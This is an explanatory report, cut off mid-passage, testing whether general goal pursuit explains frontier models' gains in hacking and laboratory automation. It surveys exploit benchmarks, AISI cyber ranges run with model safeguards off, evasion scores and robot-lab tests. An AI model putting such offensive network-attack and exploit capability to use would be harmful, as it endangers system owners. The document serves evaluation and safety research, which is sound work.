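# Does general goal-directed capability explain why frontier AI models improved at both hacking and laboratory automation?

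## What exactly is the hypothesis, and what would count against it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make them by training very large neural networks on text, code and images, then training them further on tasks where success earns a reward. Since 2023 these models have become much better at offensive cybersecurity, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. Over the same period they have become much better at laboratory automation, in which software and robots carry out experiments and a model writes the robots' instructions or picks the experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 models over two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records rapid gains in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

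Hacking and laboratory automation share almost no subject matter. Few people who can break into a company's network can also assemble a piece of DNA. The common-cause hypothesis is that most of the models' gains in both fields came from a general improvement at keeping hold of a goal through many steps and repairing mistakes along the way, which both kinds of work require. There are also more mundane explanations, some of which are hard to rule out.

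### Agents and their loop

On its own, a model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. To open a file or move a pipette, it needs tools, which are programs it can call by writing a request in an agreed format, such as a command line, a web search, a simulator or a robot's control software. Other software, called a scaffold or harness, carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes the next one. A model in such a loop is an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison defines as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) point out in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that the same model can score quite differently in another harness, so test scores measure the model and the harness together.

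A small software task illustrates the loop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that takes a skilled person 56 minutes. The person has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An agent might open the examples, guess that the new format swaps the day and the month, write a script and run it. Suppose a dozen records come out wrong. The agent prints them, sees that each lacks a date, changes the script and runs it again. Once every example matches, it has to judge whether other files might contain a case that the examples don't.

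*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, provides the laboratory counterpart. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had to join harmless pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, using a robot that moves measured drops of liquid between small wells. A human assistant gave the model the kit maker's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and a list of what each well held. The model calculated the volumes and wrote a Python script. When the script failed to load because of a fault such as the wrong name for a plastic plate, the assistant pasted the error message back and the model fixed the script in one revision. The robot then ran the script, and sequencing confirmed the expected DNA in all three attempts.

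Hacking and laboratory automation both require a model to work toward a goal by acting, seeing a result it could not fully predict, correcting its approach and checking the outcome. But both also consist largely of writing Python, so better coding could explain gains in both, which makes the similarity weaker evidence of a general ability.

A second complication in the laboratory case is that the model did better with the real robot than in the simulated version of the task, where it worked alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always use the simulator to check its own work. With the real robot, a person tried to run each script until it loaded, so scripts were checked whether or not the model chose to check them. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about whether the model could correct an error that someone showed it, but much less about whether it would have looked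 for errors itself.

### What general goal pursuit is

General goal pursuit is the ability to hold a goal over many steps, plan, check results and recover from errors, whatever the subject. The most detailed account of something like it is in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), by Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at the training-data company Surge AI. They call it goal-directed execution and divide it into four behaviours: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping to higher-level requirements during detailed work, and checking that the result is what the task required.

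Their running example is a review of a company's software subscriptions. The agent must split the job into smaller goals, such as finding the contracts and collecting usage figures, and each goal has its own loop. The researchers reconstructed one successful office task and counted 53 loops, nested up to ten levels deep. Each of the four behaviours can fail even when every step looks sensible. For example, an agent might convert all contracts to a monthly cost, which hides that an annual one renews next week. It might leave automated accounts out of the usage figures, so that a busy tool looks idle. It might cancel a cheap product that a more important one depends on. Or it might compile a tidy list of spending that omits whatever employees put on their own cards.

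All of these mistakes can happen outside office work. A laboratory agent that measures every sample perfectly but forgets the control has also lost sight of a higher-level requirement. But the same description can fit mistakes in two fields without one ability governing both. Ritchie and colleagues infer the four behaviours from records of what agents did. They don't claim that a model contains a literal list of goals, and they treat the generality of the skill as a hypothesis.

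Knowledge is separate from general goal pursuit, because a model can know a lot about a field and still have trouble completing a long task in it. By 2025, models outscored biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions, but AISI found that they still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish and sometimes failed to chain the pieces in the right order.

Coding skill, the ability to turn a decision into a working program, is harder to separate. An agent can have a lot of it and still fail at a task. When Mehta and colleagues examined a coding model's failed attempts to add features to existing software, the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, so the model could clearly program. In the failures the researchers read closely, it had, for example, dropped a requirement or tested only the cases its program already handled.

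Then there is motivation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal. They measure it as a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose a model must pick two blocks to build the tallest possible tower and can measure the blocks, imprecisely, any number of times. Random choice gives 15 cm on average. Separate tests of the model's measuring skill imply that it could reach 17 cm. It reaches 16 cm, which is half the possible gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that measures poorly would still score 1 if it built towers as tall as its skill allowed. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored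 below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to behavioural definitions like this ratio because, when a goal is out of reach, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. The denominator in the formula above would then be zero. The distinction between ability and the use of it is still useful here, because a score can rise when a model becomes more able or when it makes fuller use of the ability it already had. We cannot tell from the test results whether o4-mini-high neglected the simulator because it was bad at checking or because it was not inclined to check. The common-cause hypothesis concerns ability, and it does not require a model to have wants of its own, since a user's instruction can supply the goal.

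### Time horizon

The most familiar measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple version of that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task that takes a skilled person time *t* with probability 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*).

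On three tasks from Kwa and colleagues, the curve gives an agent with a one-hour horizon an 87% chance of fixing a faulty input file for a molecular simulation (nine minutes' work for a person), about a 52% chance of completing a 56-minute data conversion, and an 11% chance of speeding up a financial program (an eight-hour job). The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take a person, and the agent itself may need only a few minutes for an hour-long task. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

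Growth in the time horizon is some evidence of better general goal pursuit. Kwa and colleagues attribute it mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. METR also does not count sheer volume of work as a longer task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an agent that had only become a better programmer would also have a longer horizon.

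### Four levels of laboratory work

"Laboratory work" covers jobs that differ a great deal in how much knowledge, code and persistence they need. Four levels keep them apart:

1. Answering questions about protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing out a protocol and advising a person whose experiment has failed also belong at this level.
2. Writing robot code. Someone else has chosen the experiment, and the model turns it into instructions a machine can run.
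3. Choosing the next experiment. The model reads the results so far and decides what to test, which may involve no code at all.
4. Running a whole project on physical equipment, from the first plan to a verified result, with all the failed runs in between.

The DNA assembly in ABC-Bench is at level 2, even though it involved moving real liquid, because people chose the experiment, set out the materials and checked the product. Level 1 depends mostly on knowledge and reveals little about goal pursuit. A general ability should be easiest to see at levels 3 and 4, but level 4 also depends on things no model supplies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that progress in the life sciences depends on access to materials and laboratories, so slow progress there need not mean that the models are weak.

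### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that hacking and laboratory automation improved through a common cause can mean three things. The weakest version, (a), is that general goal-directed capability contributes to the gains in both. Version (b), the common-cause hypothesis proper, is that it explains most of both gains. The strongest, (c), is that it is enough by itself, so a gain in one domain predicts an equal gain in the other.

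The word "most" in (b) is ambiguous because two causes can each "explain most" of the same gain, if that means most of the gain would vanish without the cause. Suppose a task succeeds only if the model both knows the right facts and carries the job through, and each probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Success rises from 25% to 64%, a gain of 39 points. If goal pursuit had stayed at its old level, success would have reached only 40%, so 24 of the 39 points depend on better goal pursuit. By the same arithmetic, 24 of them depend on better knowledge. Evidence for (b) therefore has to show not only that general goal pursuit matters a lot, but that it matters more than the other causes.

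The word "equal" makes version (c) hard to test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Ten points on a hacking test can't be compared directly with ten points on a biology test. The fairest way to test (c) is probably to compare growth rates in time horizon, or to check whether models rank in the same order in both domains.

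### The rivals and their predictions

Shared coding skill is the most serious rival explanation. Hackers work through code and command lines, and Liu and colleagues concede that an agent can largely complete their biology tasks by writing code. If models had only become better programmers, their scores in both fields would rise even if they were no better at pursuing goals elsewhere. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports Anthropic's statement that the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. That statement is compatible with either explanation.

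Alternatively, developers may have trained for each domain separately. Both skills are valuable, and companies spent more on training every year, so both could easily have improved over the same period without a general capability driving them. CSIS suggests they would improve at different rates, because training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, and feedback from a wet lab, where people handle physical samples and liquids, is slower and more expensive.

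More computation at test time could also raise both scores. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they act, and evaluators may allow them more steps or more attempts. This rival explanation overlaps with the hypothesis, because an agent that loses track of its task after ten steps gains little from extra computation.

Finally, some of the pattern may be an artefact of measurement. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. For example, Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. By November 2026, METR's regular update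 described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Measurement can make separate skills look like one when two tests both consist of disguised programming problems, or make equal progress look unequal when a saturated biology test is compared with a difficult hacking test.

| Explanation | Correlation between the domains | Training in one domain only | A new model jumps in one domain |
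|---|---|---|---|
| General goal pursuit explains most of both gains | High on long tasks, even among models with similar coding skill | Practice on long tasks helps in both domains, even if it involves no code | Long tasks in the other domain improve too |
| Shared coding skill | High between hacking and robot code, low for choosing experiments | Coding practice helps in both; long tasks without code help little | Robot code improves, choice of experiments does not |
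| Separate training for each domain | Present only where developers trained for both | The trained domain improves and the other hardly moves | No jump in the other domain |
| More computation at test time | High when budgets grow together, lower at equal budgets | Little gain in either domain at a fixed budget | The jump shrinks when older models get the same budget |
| Measurement artefacts | Changes with the choice of tests | The gain disappears on fresh tests | The jump, or its absence, disappears on a harder test |

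A correlation alone is weak evidence, because every explanation in the table can produce one. Training experiments and uneven improvement across the two skills are better evidence. Version (c) is the easiest to refute, because a single model that improved sharply at hacking but not on an unsaturated laboratory test would be enough. Version (a) is almost impossible to refute, and not very interesting, because even a small contribution would satisfy it.

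That leaves (b). Laboratory gains mostly at level 2, where the job is to write code, with little improvement in choosing experiments at level 3, would count against it. So would finding that practice on long tasks without code did not improve hacking or laboratory work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) already provides slight evidence against (b). In its simulations, coding agents "still do not generalize to complex business workflows", and an agent with a truly general ability should have done better. The strongest support for (b) would be a model that trains on long tasks containing no code, security or biology, and then improves at both hacking and choosing experiments.

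## How much have frontier models improved at offensive cybersecurity?

In early 2024, the best models solved just over one in ten of AISI's apprentice-level security puzzles, which are pitched at the level of someone with less than a year's experience. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building and securing that network. No single test covers the whole period, because the models repeatedly became too capable for the tests. The tests also differ in how much they depend on goal pursuit and on knowledge, so some are better evidence about the common-cause hypothesis than others.

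### Three kinds of test

The least realistic kind of test is an isolated puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge. The model passes if it retrieves a secret string of characters, the flag, from a small system with a security weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). Solving one mostly depends on knowing about a type of weakness and recognising it. Some take a human expert many hours, but each tests a particular skill on a self-contained target.

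Exploit-development benchmarks use real flaws in real software. The model gets a vulnerable version of a program and a description of a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. It has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, but it needs a lot of specialist knowledge. It also needs persistence, because a working exploit usually combines several smaller pieces that each take many attempts.

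Cyber ranges are the most realistic of the three. A range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely run a multi-step attack. The model has to move from machine to machine, and something it learns on one may only become useful several machines later. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the change from puzzles to ranges, Ghanem (2025) criticized puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Success on ranges depends most on goal pursuit, although a model that lacks one crucial piece of knowledge can get stuck on a range too.

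### Puzzles and the doubling time

Average success on AISI's apprentice-level tasks reached 50% in 2025. Before April of that year, no model had completed an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. Twelve months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% in a later AISI comparison, but the gap is too small to mean much.

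AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a time horizon for cybersecurity. It prefers a success rate of 80% to the usual 50%, which makes the horizons shorter, and it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed under that limit 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

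In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

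AISI also could not measure the size of the jump well, because its suite had almost run out of hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more reliable, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is dropped from the data.

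AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The cybersecurity and software horizons therefore grew at nearly the same rate, which a common cause would explain. But better coding would also explain it, and some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks.

### Writing exploits

By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers considered the existing public exploit benchmarks too easy for Mythos Preview, so *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reported the model's results on two new benchmarks led by academic groups. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for 16 capabilities, the highest of which is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code inside the program. Mythos Preview achieved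 arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard harness, though one did so twice in a proprietary harness.

ExploitGym tests models on 898 vulnerabilities and gives no partial credit. With two hours for each vulnerability, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, succeeded on 15.

Anthropic ran these Claude trials itself, and some people suspected it of exaggerating. To check, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025 (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

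The two models had looked equal to many observers partly because of how they were tested. Some evaluators had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before training was complete, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum, and a gap appeared on harder tests.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

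The improvement within cybersecurity was uneven, with most of the jump in writing exploits rather than finding flaws. The search for flaws divides easily into many short searches that run in parallel, whereas an exploit requires a series of steps in which an early mistake ruins the later ones. Better goal pursuit would therefore produce a jump mostly in exploits. Extra practice at writing exploits would too, although Anthropic attributes the model's skills to broader training.

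Half a year later, ExploitBench was also too easy. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra's training data covered some of these old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

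The drop from 100% to 39.0% suggests that Astra's perfect score depended a good deal on memory, unless the new flaws are harder. Memory can't fully explain its improvement, because Astra also did much better on the new flaws than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 42.4% on ExploitGym isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898 (about 17%), because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark with 869 flaws and limited the number of tokens but not the time.

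### The first two cyber ranges

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The second, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on both ranges.

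With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single run at any budget completed 22 of the 32 steps. A human expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps, out of an estimated 14 for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps are therefore much longer on average, and the step count overstates how close the run came to completing the attack. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

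The study also found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget grew by the same factor, and it did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

Larger token budgets explain only a minor part of the progress on this range, which is evidence against the rival explanation that newer models do better mainly because they use more computation at test time. Using ten times as many tokens improved a model's result by at most 59%, while eighteen months of new models improved it almost sixfold with the number of tokens held fixed. A larger budget would not have helped GPT-4o either, since Epoch AI notes that it stopped making progress long before it used up its 10 million tokens.

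AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. This only slightly supports the hypothesis, because an agent can also stall for lack of knowledge. GPT-4o may have stopped because it failed to keep track of the attack or because it lacked the knowledge to continue.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 on the same budget of 100 million tokens. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so this failure is not evidence about its knowledge of that equipment. A newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower,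 which it did in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets compared with real companies' networks. The model started inside the network, AISI had built in an attack route for it to find, nobody was defending the machines, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no planted attack route. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network without being given any passwords.

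AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and its twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

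The newer model was also cheaper and faster. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The time of about five hours given in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what the models can do, which is what matters for the common-cause hypothesis, rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Automated protection software was running on the network, but no security team was watching it, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, in effect a foothold inside the network from the start. This makes the 12 successes much better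 evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Zorz lists further differences from a real target. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and ran with one of Windows' built-in protections turned off for technical reasons. A small network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

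The models formed hypotheses about the defended systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is the part of the hacking results most similar to choosing the next experiment in a laboratory. But the models also used detailed knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, and did a great deal of programming. A description of successful runs can't establish whether the older model lacked the experimental reasoning, the technical knowledge or the programming skill.

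### Where GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is more informative, because several evaluators gave both models the same tests, some short and some long. One evaluator was Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attack simulation | Short, isolated tasks | 94% | 100% | Irregular |
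| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | Short, isolated tasks | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Short, isolated tasks | 51% | 52% | Irregular |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering of privately written programs, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | OpenAI |
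| Zero Energy | A whole defended network | 0 | 11 of 11 | AISI |

At first sight, the table supports the goal-pursuit explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older model was already strong on many short tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. It seems to have had most of the individual skills but too little ability to combine them.

A simpler explanation, though, could be that the models improved at individual skills. Suppose an attack needs ten skills in a row and the model gets each one right 85% of the time, with no chance to try again. It completes the attack in only 20% of runs. If it got each skill right every time, it would always succeed, even if it were no better at planning or recovering from mistakes. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can try again, and how well they use those chances is part of goal pursuit. Still, modest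 gains on short tasks can produce a large gain on a long one. SRE-Bench also shows that at least one of the underlying skills improved a lot. Its programs are private, so they are unlikely to have been in either model's training data.

Testers reached different findings about Astra's limits. Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI's own experts saw it find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and produce a working exploit for the official release after 41 hours in total. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The experts contributed no ideas, but they let the model use up to 64 subagents (additional agents that share the work) at its highest reasoning setting. Differences in the number of subagents and the reasoning setting may therefore explain some of the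 disagreement.

Astra's success on long attack scenarios more than doubled, but its evasion score rose by only one point, despite having plenty of room to improve. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a general gain in capability is enough by itself to improve every hacking skill.

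## How much have frontier models improved at laboratory work, and what do the tests measure?

Models have also improved at laboratory work, but there is less evidence for this than for hacking, and less still for work that models do more independently. AISI has tested models released between 2022 and late 2025 with written questions about experiments. Only a handful of studies have let a model decide what a real laboratory should do next, and in the best documented of them people still did a good deal of the work. This makes the common-cause hypothesis harder to test, because general goal pursuit should matter most in independent work, which few studies have tested.

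### Advice and written protocols

For level 1, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 40% below the experts' score in biology, which is a score of roughly 23%. A model first beat the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61%.

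AISI tests protocol writing with three longer tasks in which a model must write out a complex procedure in full. Other language models grade the result out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so the experiment could not work. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI later tried selected ones in a wet lab and confirmed they were feasible. This supports the grading scale, but we can't infer from it what share of model-written protocols would work. AISI also reports that models now beat experts at writing protocols, but doesn't give the experts' score.

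Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and call for advice on how to fix it. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which on the biology questions means about 83% against 44%.

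Models took about a year longer to beat experts when the questions included photographs, such as a dish of bacterial colonies or an instrument's display. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on AISI's three photograph-based tasks, and no model outperformed them until mid-2025. Since both sets of questions cover everyday laboratory problems, the delay probably reflects weaker vision. This is a small example of laboratory performance depending on a specific ability unrelated to goal pursuit.

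In all of these tests, the model gives an answer but never learns the result of following it. A model could improve a lot at them by learning more biology and reasoning better about single questions, without getting better at recovering from its own mistakes. Protocol writing is a partial exception because the model has to keep a long plan consistent, but it still gets no results to react to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that researchers with doctorates give.

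One of AISI's biology tests does involve acting and seeing results. The model has to design a plasmid as a text file, with access to web search and biology software. In the easier version, AISI supplies the database keys for the DNA sequences. In the harder one, the model has to work out which sequences it needs and where to find them. By 2025, models could often find the sequences from high-level instructions but still struggled to complete the whole design. They had improved at the separate steps sooner than at the full task, much as GPT-5.6 Sol was strong on short hacking tasks but failed on a whole network.

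### Writing code for a robot

The clearest test of level 2 is the robot task in ABC-Bench. The model must write a Python script that instructs an OpenTrons liquid handler, a fairly cheap laboratory robot, to join DNA fragments by a standard technique. The model can use a command line, web search and the robot maker's simulator. A program then checks whether the script runs, moves the right volumes of the right liquids, and incubates them correctly, with partial credit for each criterion.

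Liu and colleagues gave eight models ten attempts each, at the highest reasoning setting or token limit available.

| | Mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
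| Human experts (nine people) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Every model did much better than the average expert, but the experts were at a disadvantage. They were biologists with at least two years of Python experience, paid $200 for up to five hours of work, and several made programming errors. They got no feedback that might have prompted them to spend more time checking. Liu and colleagues concede that the benchmark's focus on code may have led them to underestimate the experts' abilities. The gap of 0.80 between the best models and the experts therefore mostly reflects a difference in programming skill, and it doesn't show which would be more useful in a laboratory.

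The table also shows mixed progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months earlier, in May 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus scores probably changed little because Opus 4 was already near the top of the scale. Two models scored a perfect 1.00, so the task is now saturated.

Claude Sonnet 4's standard error of 0.14 over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1. The model must therefore have done very well on some runs and very badly on others, with few middling results. That pattern fits scripts that either worked or failed outright. The simulator should have caught many outright failures if the model had used it and acted on the result. So Sonnet 4.6 may have improved by checking its work more consistently,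 which is part of general goal pursuit, or by writing better code the first time.

The three successful physical trials with o4-mini-high, in which a person supplied photographs and error messages, show little more than that a model's script can work on real liquids. The DNA fragment was the commercial kit's positive control, which manufacturers include because it is known to work, so the chemistry was unlikely to cause problems. Three trials is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of only 40% would have about a one in sixteen chance of succeeding three times in a row.

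The models were weakest on the benchmark's dual-use design task, for which no published protocol exists. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are worse at solving novel problems. If so, high scores on the robot task depend partly on public documentation of both the technique and the robot's programming commands. Writing robot code has nevertheless become a standard test for models. SecureBio, the organisation behind ABC-Bench, includes it among the agent tasks in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

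### Choosing the next experiment

Level 3 is more useful for testing the hypothesis, because deciding what to try next doesn't have to involve programming a robot. An early example is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biosecurity startup Red Queen Bio, described in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). GPT-5 proposed changes to a protocol for cloning DNA, then used data from the new experiments to suggest more. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* explains that the company chose a benign system and limited the scope of the task for safety reasons.

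Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger experiment in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, aiming to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break cells open, keep the resulting mixture of cellular machinery (the lysate), and add DNA that encodes the desired protein along with salts, energy sources and other chemicals. The ingredients interact, which makes it hard to predict which mixture will produce the most protein for the money. The experiment used a protein that glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness.

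Each round of the loop had the same basic steps:

1. GPT-5 chose the mixtures for a batch of plastic plates with 384 small wells each. A plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls.
2. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design, for example that the volumes fitted in the well and the reagents were in stock. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
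3. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the brightness.
4. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries with its hypotheses, and designed the next batch.

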